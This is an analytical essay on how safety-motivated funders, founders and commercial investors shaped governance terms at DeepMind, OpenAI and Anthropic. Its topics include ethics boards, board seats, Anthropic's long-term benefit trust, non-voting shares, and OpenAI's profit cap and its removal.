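Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to let anyone use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence work. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later described these as conditions of the sale. They had leverage because Google was mostly paying for a research team whose members could leave, and because Facebook had also been interested in buying the lab. By some later accounts, Facebook offered more money but would not promise an ethics board. If so, the founders accepted a lower price to get one.

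Tallinn, who had served on DeepMind's board, may have encouraged them. But Shane Legg, the third co-founder, had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before DeepMind existed, so the founders had little need for an investor to raise the subject.

The ethics board was a weak safeguard. Google never published the names of its members, and DeepMind's managers later asked for much more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), drawing on a Wall Street Journal story, says their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

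The founders had much less to bargain with by then. They had already sold the company, and Google wanted its research to earn money. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, according to the technology site techyes. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's entire grant to OpenAI would have covered about two and a half weeks of losses. The founders could have threatened to resign, but they would have needed another very rich backer to take the lab with them.

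DeepMind has since lost more of its independence. Hassabis gave up the chief executive title in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, now leads the lab. Google said Hassabis was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. But three DeepMind engineers said the change shifted power from London to California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). One of them called it a small step in a longer trend. The limit on military use also looks weaker. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which was separate from its promise to DeepMind but largely overlapped with it.

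DeepMind's history fits the view that founders proposed the safety terms. It also suggests that commercial funders sometimes accept such terms, although Google gave up little by agreeing to a board whose powers it never made public. The founders got their terms before the sale, while they still owned something Google wanted. When they asked for more afterward, Google could refuse.

### Why OpenAI began as a nonprofit

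Google's ownership of DeepMind was one reason for founding OpenAI. In a May 2015 email that later came out in litigation, Altman told Musk that if somebody was going to build very powerful AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world, with startup-like pay for the staff. When OpenAI launched that December, it said that as a nonprofit it could concentrate on doing good because it didn't need to make money for investors.

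Altman was then president of Y Combinator, the best-known training programme and investor for young startups, and knew many venture capitalists. He could probably have raised money for an ordinary company, so the founders seem to have chosen the nonprofit form without a donor having to persuade them.

Musk, the most important early donor, did not ask for the nonprofit structure. A few weeks before the launch he wrote that it did not seem optimal, and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. He still helped to make the nonprofit credible. He pushed OpenAI to announce a larger sum, $1 billion in commitments, so that it would not look hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and he offered to cover whatever other donors did not. He was also a co-founder and co-chair, so it is hard to separate what he wanted as a funder from what he wanted as one of the people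 in charge.

OpenAI did not announce any conditions from the other founding donors, or from Tallinn, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and several others when they began to give in February 2018. OpenAI said in a post that it was broadening its base of funders to pay for more staff and computing. It also named three new advisers in the post, none of whom was a new donor. If Tallinn obtained any formal influence at OpenAI, the lab did not make it public.

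### Musk's demand for control

Elon Musk made the most forceful demand of any early OpenAI funder when he sought control of the lab. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded they needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and they began to discuss a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive.

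Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other co-founders, objected in an email to Musk that September. They feared that his plan could give one person absolute control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They pointed out that OpenAI existed to prevent that kind of dictatorship. They were also worried about Altman, and in the same email they asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

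Musk replied that the others should either leave and start something of their own or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He made further funding conditional on a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he would be funding somebody else's startup for free. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But OpenAI set up its capped-profit company about eighteen months later, so Musk's demand at most delayed the change.

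In 2026, the two sides gave a jury conflicting accounts of the break. Musk testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused and tried to merge it into Tesla, his car company. Musk's lawyers pointed to an entry in Brockman's journal, which said it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it never ruled on who was right, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

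In February 2018, OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving the board to avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI, and that he would continue to donate. OpenAI later said in court that his direct donations had already stopped in 2017. The announcement didn't mention the negotiation over terms, which was the most serious in the lab's early history, and other negotiations may also have gone unreported.

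OpenAI's co-founders turned down Musk, their largest donor, because they disliked what he wanted in return, even though they needed far more money. He had given about $38 million, more than a quarter of OpenAI's total cash donations, which the company has put at less than $140 million. The refusal supports the sceptics' picture of founders who set their own terms.

Brockman and Sutskever opposed Musk's control of OpenAI partly on safety grounds, which also complicates the idea that control by a safety-motivated funder makes a lab safer. Musk had warned about AI for years and was as motivated by safety as any other OpenAI donor, but that was not enough to reassure them about how he would use control. Whether they were right depends on how he would have used it.

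### The seat that came with $30 million

Open Philanthropy's grant came in March 2017, a few months before the quarrel with Musk. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed something larger, a grant for OpenAI's general work with a board seat and oversight role for Karnofsky. It then held further talks with OpenAI and consulted other labs and safety groups before going ahead.

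Among the deals described here, this is the clearest case of a safety-motivated funder shaping the terms. OpenAI had asked about funding for research, and the foundation responded with a proposal that gave the foundation a say in how the lab was run. OpenAI's staff reviewed the foundation's account before publication, so it may leave out any hard bargaining.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later remembered the deal as friendly. In an online exchange about the grant, he wrote that Altman's attitude was closer to an invitation to join in, with no hard feelings if the foundation declined, than an attempt to sell a board seat to escape a worse deal elsewhere. Moskovitz added that young companies often give their main investors a seat and want to be on good terms with them.

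Both accounts can be true. The foundation asked for the seat, and OpenAI granted it with little resistance. The foundation cared mainly about the partnership, so it probably would not have given $30 million without the seat. By Moskovitz's account, OpenAI could have managed without the money.

Somebody in the same exchange was puzzled that OpenAI would have offered a board seat, which seemed a lot to give up, if it could have raised the money on easier terms. Moskovitz thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have run short of money sooner and held its 2019 fundraising earlier, or its first donors would have given more. He thought OpenAI would almost certainly have got started anyway. He was sceptical that the foundation had added to AI progress, and even hoped that its involvement had slowed it.

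Another critic answered by comparing research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough that brings in the next investor. $30 million then buys 30 draws, with about a 26% chance of at least one success. Those 30 extra draws would raise the chance from about 63% to about 73% for a lab that could already afford 100, and would add almost nothing for a lab that could already afford 1,000. Moskovitz rejected the analogy. As a board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, he had seen it raise money repeatedly with a good story and modest progress.

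How much the grant mattered therefore depends on how much other money OpenAI could get. Moskovitz mentioned the founders' $1 billion in pledges, but most of that money never arrived. The grant came to more than a fifth of the cash OpenAI received from donors. Musk also stopped giving the same year. Altman may have been relaxed about the grant in early 2017 because he still expected Musk to pay. By the end of the year, OpenAI may have needed it more than either side had foreseen.

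OpenAI gave up little formal power in return. The foundation announced no veto and no right to choose Karnofsky's successor. But it planned informal reviews every year and a fuller one before deciding whether to renew the grant, which gave OpenAI a reason to keep the foundation happy. That reason weakened in July 2019, before the three-year grant ended, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, compared with the foundation's $10 million a year.

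OpenAI had also moved towards Open Philanthropy's views before the grant began, so that change is hard to credit to the board seat. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy worried that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material that allowed for such secrecy, and the foundation no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

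### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had just co-founded Anthropic, so he had an obvious conflict of interest. Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had previously been at Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped set up with a large grant. Two years later she was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman.

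Her vote was connected to the $30 million grant, but too loosely to count as something the money bought. The grant's three years had ended, and the foundation had no announced right to name a successor, so it depended on OpenAI's directors to choose someone it would have liked. Karnofsky's presence probably made that more likely, because the directors had worked with somebody from his circle for four years and could judge what another such person would bring.

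But OpenAI sometimes chose safety-minded directors without a grant. One was Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined by 2019 with no announced donation attached and who also voted to dismiss Altman. So there is a fair chance that somebody with views like Toner's would have been on the board in 2023 anyway. The grant deserves some credit for Toner's seat and clearly more for Karnofsky's.

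### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic's founders had a public purpose in mind from the start. The earliest version of the company's charter, from 2021, committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly for the improvement of humanity, according to Willison (2026). Later versions changed the last phrase to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Several of the founders had been early employees of OpenAI and had watched that nonprofit take on investors, which Anthropic would have from the beginning.

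Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first main funding round, in 2021. The financing documents for that round were the first to include the committee that became the trust, two years before it was due to elect any board members. Anthropic says it had been developing the idea since its founding. It does not say that Tallinn or anyone else asked for the committee, or how much of the board the committee would eventually have chosen.

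Later events also suggest that the company was in charge of the design. Anthropic worked with its outside lawyers to improve the legal structure before 2023. Morley and colleagues add that they and the company worked closely with Seth Berman and Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search. An investor who had fought for a trust would probably have wanted a say in who ran it, but no investor is known to have had one.

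Tallinn and the other investors still had to agree to the plan. They included Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation concerned with long-term risks, so the plan had a sympathetic audience. It is much harder to tell whether a venture firm would have refused. Anthropic had no product in 2021, but its founders had led some of OpenAI's best-known research and may well have had other offers. The company has not said which investors it turned down or whether any objected to the committee.

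The Series A investors ended up with one right that directly affects the trust. They can block one way of changing it without the trustees' consent, which requires separate votes of approval from the founders, the Series A investors and the later investors with voting preferred stock. At least half of the Series A stock has to approve. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the clause. It was written by Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the labs' safety commitments and obtained the company's charter and its past versions from the State of Delaware.

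New shares dilute an ordinary vote but not a separate one. Suppose the Series A stock has shrunk to 2% of all the company's votes, and holders of 60% of it oppose a change to the trust. They would have only 1.2% of the votes in an ordinary vote, but they could block the change in the separate one. The same clause still allows the change despite their opposition if 85% of all the company's voting stock supports it.

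This vote is the best candidate for a lasting control right that safety-motivated investors obtained at Anthropic. But investors in early rounds often get separate votes on changes that affect them, so any lead investor might have received it. The clause also protects a class of stock that did not exist until 2023. The Series A investors may have negotiated the vote at the start, or Anthropic may have added it later because it expected them to defend the trust.

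### FTX's money came without votes

In April 2022, Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second round, which raised $580 million, more than four times as much as the first. According to Anthropic, two of his colleagues and Tallinn also took part. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and had said that he cared about AI risk. FTX supplied roughly $500 million of the total. Based on that amount alone, he could have expected more influence over the company than any other investor.

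He seems to have got almost none. When FTX collapsed that November, people outside Anthropic could not tell what the shares entitled their owner to. A commenter in *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* guessed that they might have no votes at all. That guess was right, to judge from press reports in 2024, when the bankruptcy estate was selling the shares and reporters described them as non-voting. Dario Amodei has since said that Anthropic saw enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him shares without votes. The charter does provide for non-voting preferred stock. (The same commenter expected the estate to struggle to get its money back. It sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.)

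The largest early investment from someone who professed to care about safety carried no known power over Anthropic. Anthropic set that limit, and was lucky it did, because FTX's bankruptcy estate had a duty to raise as much cash as it could for people who had lost money. If the shares had carried votes, the estate could have voted them or sold them to a buyer with no interest in safety.

Control attached to shares generally has this weakness. An investor may have excellent motives, but the shares can pass to an heir, a creditor or the highest bidder. A funder who wants lasting influence needs a form of control that doesn't transfer when shares are sold, which is one reason to use a trust.

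### The venture firm that was there for the trust

Anthropic created the trust's Class T stock only when its Series C closed in May 2023. Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm, led that round. At the same time, Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by Series C and later investors. It said it wanted investors' views represented directly.

The timing bears on whether commercial investors would have refused the trust. Spark invested as the company was giving the trust, a group of outsiders, the power to elect a majority of the board within four years, and evidently found this tolerable. The trust would start with one of five directors, the same number as the new investors, so Spark, like the first investors, was mostly giving up future influence.

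That is good evidence about 2023 but much weaker evidence about 2021. By the time of the Series C, the rush to fund AI startups after ChatGPT's release was under way, and the plan for a trust had been in Anthropic's documents for two years. Spark may have accepted the trust as an existing part of the deal. It might have fought the same clause if Anthropic had first proposed it that spring.

The safety-motivated investors may have made the trust easier to create by consenting to it, even if they never asked for it. Changing a Delaware company's charter normally takes a vote of its stockholders as well as its board. By 2023 some of the investors entitled to vote were people like Tallinn, who had accepted the plan two years earlier and had little reason to oppose it. Venture firms in their place might have used the new funding round to challenge it.

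### Which terms a funder demanded

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board, which included a share in overseeing safety and governance, is the only lasting term in these deals that can be traced in the public record to a safety-motivated funder's request. OpenAI granted it readily, and it gave the foundation one vote on a board that others controlled. Musk demanded far more but got only a promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that promise did not last. The investors' director at Anthropic probably came out of negotiations with the Series C investors, but a commercial firm led that group and the director's role was to represent investors.

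The more ambitious terms came from founders. DeepMind's founders set the conditions for Google, Altman proposed the nonprofit, and Anthropic's founders planned the trust. Tallinn and Moskovitz may have argued for some of these terms in private, and the quarrel at OpenAI shows how much can stay private for years. From what is known, though, the argument that their money made Anthropic safer depends on whether other investors would have rejected the plan they accepted in 2021.

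## Which terms commercial investors accepted and which they had removed

Anthropic has not said whether anyone refused to invest in 2021 because of the planned trust, so the best substitute evidence is how commercial investors responded when labs offered them unusual terms. At OpenAI they accepted a limit on their profits, but five years later they made new investment conditional on a change in the company's structure. At Anthropic they paid tens of billions of dollars for shares that gave them almost no say in the company.

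### How the profit cap worked

In March 2019, OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. It expected to set lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress, and it negotiated each investor's cap separately. Employees also had capped returns.

An investor who pays $10 million for 1% of the company values it at $1 billion. The cap limits the investor's return to 100 times the investment, or $1 billion. A 1% stake is worth that much when the company is worth $100 billion, so the cap has no effect until then. Above that value, every extra dollar from the stake goes to the nonprofit.

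| Value of the company | Value of a 1% stake | Investor's part | Nonprofit's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $852 billion | $8.52 billion | $1 billion | $7.52 billion |

The last row uses OpenAI's May 2026 valuation from AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2019, some critics saw the cap as a formality. TechCrunch worked through the same $10 million example and reported a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI startups. At the May 2026 valuation, a cap on those terms would have sent 88% of the stake's value to the nonprofit.

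The example assumes that the investor still owns 1%. In practice, issuing new shares dilutes existing stakes, which raises the company valuation at which the cap binds. If the stake shrank to 0.4%, the cap would bind at $250 billion. This threshold also rises with the starting price, so if the investor had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion, the cap would bind at $300 billion before any dilution.

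A cap can cost an investor a lot even if it will probably never apply. Suppose the 1% stake has a 90% chance of ending up worthless, a 9% chance of being part of a $50 billion company and a 1% chance of being part of a $1 trillion company. Without a cap, its expected value is $145 million, of which $100 million comes from the 1% chance. A $1 billion cap cuts that part to $10 million and the total to $55 million, a loss of 62%. But $55 million is still a very good expected return on $10 million, so the investor might well accept the cap.

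### Who invested under the cap

Some commercial investors accepted OpenAI's terms. The first round raised a little over $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), and the investors included Khosla Ventures, an ordinary venture firm. Microsoft did not join that round but invested $1 billion later in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

OpenAI raised little commercial money under the cap at first. It estimated in 2019 that it would need about $10 billion, and its first round raised roughly 1% of that. Quartz (2026) reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that year that other potential investors had declined to invest in OpenAI before Microsoft backed it. Microsoft was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, which gave Nadella a reason to stress how risky the deal had been. His testimony also doesn't show that the cap deterred the others, since OpenAI's lack of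 a product could have been enough.

OpenAI's profit caps fell quickly for new investors. Stein-Perlman's *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* corrects the common belief that every investor was capped at 100 times their investment. According to it, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". This fits Microsoft's target return, which a January 2023 memo to its board put at $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the money.

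The same deal weakened the cap, which OpenAI did not advertise. From 2025, Microsoft's limit was to rise by 20% a year, doubling in just under four years. A limit that grows this fast works more like a priority claim on a 20% annual return. If the company grows more slowly than that, the cap rises faster than the investor's returns. Newspapers reported the increase in 2023, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it when Stein-Perlman wrote. The memo came out in court three years later. The advertising view predicts this sort of change, since the public still knew OpenAI as a capped-profit company while the caps were getting looser.

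*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and witness for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to earn $275 billion to pay all the claims under the 2023 agreement in full. The nonprofit had a capped claim worth $6.08 billion, about 2% of the total, in return for technology valued at $60.8 million. It would also get whatever remained after the $275 billion, so almost all of its potential gain depended on OpenAI earning more than that. Schizer pointed out that the 20% increases would come out of this remainder.

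OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement from that April, put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. It stated that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash without owing investors anything. OpenAI's paperwork also advised investors to view their stakes in the spirit of a donation, because nobody could be sure what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived.

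Investors could readily accept such a warning if they thought OpenAI was unlikely to act on it. Microsoft's board memo from the same year as the Aestas agreement included a $92 billion target, so at least the largest investor did not see itself as a donor. The warning did give OpenAI an answer to anyone who later complained about missing profits. But investors' acceptance of it is weak evidence that they will take a serious risk of getting nothing for the sake of a mission.

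### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft also agreed to a limit on how it could use OpenAI's technology. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could choose whether to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with the mission. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to any AGI that OpenAI built.

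For a safety-motivated funder, this term was potentially more useful than the profit cap, because it would have let the nonprofit keep its most powerful system from a company with a strong commercial incentive to sell it. For years OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

The definition of AGI used in the clause changed in Microsoft's favour. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press report that the two companies had agreed on a financial test by 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, which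 came to about $100 billion. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights at roughly the point where OpenAI could pay it in full.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer said that the 2023 agreement also extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, gave it exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology, and let it place 20 engineers at the lab for the first three years. Nadella acknowledged that this would make one in ten engineers at OpenAI a Microsoft employee.

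OpenAI and Microsoft removed the rest of the clause in two steps. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, with what OpenAI (2025) called "appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 the companies removed the last financial term that depended on AGI. OpenAI will now share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to Microsoft's announcement. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect.

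Microsoft made concessions too. Its licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can sell through other cloud companies, and the revenue share now has a ceiling, reportedly $38 billion. Both companies wanted more freedom, and in bargaining for it they traded away the term that mattered for safety. Microsoft gave up little by accepting that term in 2019, when AGI seemed remote, but the potential loss looked larger as the models improved.

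Microsoft showed much less interest in votes. It held a non-voting observer seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit for less than a year and gave it up in July 2024. In May 2025, after six years as OpenAI's largest backer, it had no seat on that board. Its contracts had given it access to the technology, a share of revenue and a rising claim on profits.

### Money that depended on restructuring

By late 2024 new investors would no longer accept OpenAI's old structure. In October OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The venture firm Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and Khosla Ventures joined. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that these investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not changed its structure within two years. The Georgetown research centre CSET (2024) reported that OpenAI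 had told the investors it would become a more traditional for-profit company.

The investors had bought notes, a form of debt that would convert into a little over 4% of OpenAI's shares if the company met the conditions. If it did not, they could demand repayment or try to negotiate a larger stake, as heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* explained. A larger stake for the same money would mean a lower valuation.

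The cap had become a serious problem, probably because new investors had been getting single-digit limits since 2021. A limit of 100 times would hardly have mattered to anyone who invested at a $157 billion valuation, since it would bind only when OpenAI was worth $15.7 trillion. But a limit of five times, for example, would bind at $785 billion before dilution, and OpenAI's valuation passed that level within two years.

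That December, OpenAI itself argued for a change, saying that investors wanted to back it but "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" when so much capital was involved. According to Fortune (2024), it had to satisfy people who might previously have turned it down because of its corporate structure and the cap. The first plan would have gone well beyond removing the cap. A public benefit corporation would have run and controlled the business, and the nonprofit would have hired its own staff to do charitable work in areas such as health and education.

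In May 2025, after talks with two state attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control but kept its plan to replace capped claims on profit with ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies.

Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the company's structure. The money OpenAI did raise was conditional on near-term changes to that structure.

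The lawyers' account is the closest thing to direct evidence that commercial investors refused a lab's unusual terms, but the lawyers were trying to persuade an official not to block the restructuring, and they named no investor who had declined. They complained that OpenAI could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests", so it is unclear whether investors disliked the cap itself or just the complexity. OpenAI's insiders had their own reasons to want the change, since the cap also applied to employees and rivals were offering researchers very large pay packages. An investor condition requiring the change may therefore have been convenient for OpenAI's managers.

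SoftBank's payments fit the lawyers' account. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that. It paid $7.5 billion of its own $30 billion share in April. It paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, two months after the restructuring, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

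A funding round that August, before OpenAI finished the change, was so popular that some early investors reportedly resented being pushed aside for new ones (Smith (2025), in *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed*). But OpenAI had already promised ordinary stock, so the investors who accepted the cap did not expect it to last.

The cap ended on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, compared with the $92 billion it had aimed for in 2023. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%.

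The exchange was good for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and bad if it does extremely well. Microsoft's stake implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company, so the nonprofit's 26% was worth about $130 billion. Under the 2023 terms, if OpenAI had been able to pay out the full $500 billion, capped claims would have taken $275 billion and left the nonprofit $225 billion. One 20% increase in every cap would have reduced the nonprofit's share to $170 billion, and the claims of investors who arrived after 2023 would have reduced it further. If OpenAI ended up worth $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received very little under the old terms, while 26% would be worth $52 billion. At $2 trillion, it would have received well over $1 trillion under the old terms, compared with $520 billion now. The exchange gave investors back their claim on the very largest profits,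 which the cap was supposed to make them less interested in.

### Shares with no say

Commercial investors have accepted limits on their votes far more readily than caps on their profits. Anthropic restricted votes but never capped anyone's profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, excluding extra shares the underwriters could buy. Both hold non-voting Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares.

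Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Of this, $12.5 billion came from Google and AMD and counted towards financing they had already promised, so the total overstates how much new money investors committed.

These buyers may not mind lacking votes. Five of the seven sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so they gain from its growth even if the shares do badly. Suppliers also have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. These contracts give them protection that an ordinary shareholder would have to seek through votes, though Zinner found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company.

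Members of the public also bought shares, without any such contracts. Buyers took 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, even though the founders will still outvote everyone else on most questions and the trust elects most of the directors. The prospectus warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) noted that the original plan was to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, so the offering grew by 19% and the final price was above the range. Anthropic issued about 956 million of the shares, and its seven co-founders sold the rest.

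Buyers of technology shares have had years to get used to unequal voting rights. Jay Ritter found unequal voting shares at 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025. Lichtenberg reported that Ritter's figure for all American listings that year was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

An individual with $10,000 of stock loses very little by giving up votes, because a stake that small has no real influence over a large company under any voting rules. Pension funds and other big investors lose more, because together they could otherwise remove a bad board. They still buy the shares, since staying out of the largest technology companies could cost them more than bad governance does.

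But Ritter's figures are mostly about founders, who gain when the share price rises. Anthropic's founders each owned about 240 million ordinary shares when the company filed its prospectus, so public buyers could expect to share at least that interest with them. The trustees' role is harder to compare with anything in Ritter's data. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, counted the trust as part of an "unusual governance structure" that the founders' extra votes would reinforce. The listing is the best evidence so far that ordinary investors will accept such a trust in a company they badly want to own.

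### Whether investors paid less

Investors can accept a term but pay less for the shares because of it. Before Anthropic's listing, a June 2026 news report, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, warned that the company's complicated governance could delay the sale and reduce its valuation. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, gave Anthropic's governance 8 out of 10 but thought the score could fall as low as 5.5 or rise to 8.5 once the prospectus came out.

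The final price makes a large discount less plausible, but a small one is still possible. The bankers may have allowed for the trust when they set the original range. If the trust lowered the company's value by 2%, the shares would have sold for about $84.70 without it, rather than $83. On 20 November, the second day of trading, they fell to nearly $83 and then closed at $88.91. A $1.70 difference would be too small to detect among movements of that size, although over 980 million shares it would total about $1.7 billion.

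The trust could also have raised Anthropic's share price by helping the company hire researchers or by reassuring customers. Nobody has separated this effect from investors' general demand for AI stocks.

Ritter's data on later returns don't settle the matter either. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal voting shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. Perhaps investors initially paid less for the shares because of their weak votes, and the price later recovered. Or perhaps founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping control, and investors underestimated how well those companies would do. Only the first explanation implies that weak votes lowered the share price.

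The discount is easier to see at OpenAI. The 2024 investors had a written right to their money back, or a chance to bargain for more shares, if the structure stayed as it was. That shows they thought the shares would be worth less without the change, though not how much of the difference was due to the profit cap and how much to the nonprofit's control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer in *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* that removing the nonprofit's control would significantly improve OpenAI's value to investors. Nadella suggested at the trial that Microsoft, as an early investor, might have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become a regular company instead of a PBC.

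### Labs without safety-motivated money

Labs funded by commercial investors show which features appear without safety-motivated funders. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation (PBC). OpenAI's lawyers noted in May 2025 that xAI had no charitable mission and had still raised more than $12 billion. xAI had quietly given up its PBC status in 2024, although Altman and OpenAI's lawyers still described it as a PBC. Its investors evidently accepted the status, but having it did not prevent the company from giving it up.

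Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that year, largely from venture firms. It had no product and did not plan to sell one until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is a public benefit corporation. It raised about $2 billion in 2025 in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Murati reportedly kept a deciding vote on its board.

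So commercial investors will fund a PBC, a founder with overwhelming control and a lab that intends to go without revenue for years. A safety-motivated funder deserves little credit for obtaining any of these. But none of the three labs has announced a cap on profits or a body like Anthropic's trust, whose members have no financial stake and choose most of the directors. Investors may have ruled these terms out, but it is at least as likely that nobody proposed them, because a founder who can keep control has less reason to give it to trustees.

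All three also raised their money after ChatGPT's release, from investors who were afraid of missing the next OpenAI, an advantage Anthropic's founders didn't have in 2021.

### Limits on profit and limits on control

Investors at these labs seem to have minded limits on profit more than limits on control. The clearest test is OpenAI's restructuring, which removed the profit cap but under which the nonprofit was to keep the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and to block a sale or a change of mission. SoftBank still paid its remaining $22.5 billion, and Microsoft supported the deal.

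That result is easy to explain, because a profit cap automatically takes money from investors in the outcomes they hope for most. A nonprofit or a trust hurts them only if it uses its power against their interests, which they may think unlikely. Investors in OpenAI had particular reason to think so, because its board had dismissed Altman in 2023 and taken him back within days. They might have fought the board's power much harder if they had expected the board to win such a dispute.

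There is also evidence that investors wanted the nonprofit's control removed. An AI investor quoted in *Non-profit motives*, an article written after Altman's return, complained that OpenAI's structure "defies corporate physics". OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have ended both the nonprofit's control and the cap, and the resistance came from state officials, not shareholders. Investors may have accepted the removal of the cap alone because they couldn't get both. Nobody offered them a deal that kept the cap and removed the nonprofit's control, so their choice doesn't show how much they would have paid to remove each.

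When demand for the shares was high enough, investors accepted limits on both their returns and their power. Microsoft invested its $10 billion under a loose cap on returns, just after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, and Anthropic's public buyers took shares with almost no power. In October 2024, OpenAI raised what was then the largest venture round on record, but it still had to promise a new structure. It expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion, and it would soon need far more than it had just raised. A lab can refuse an investor's conditions only if others will supply all the money it needs on its own terms.

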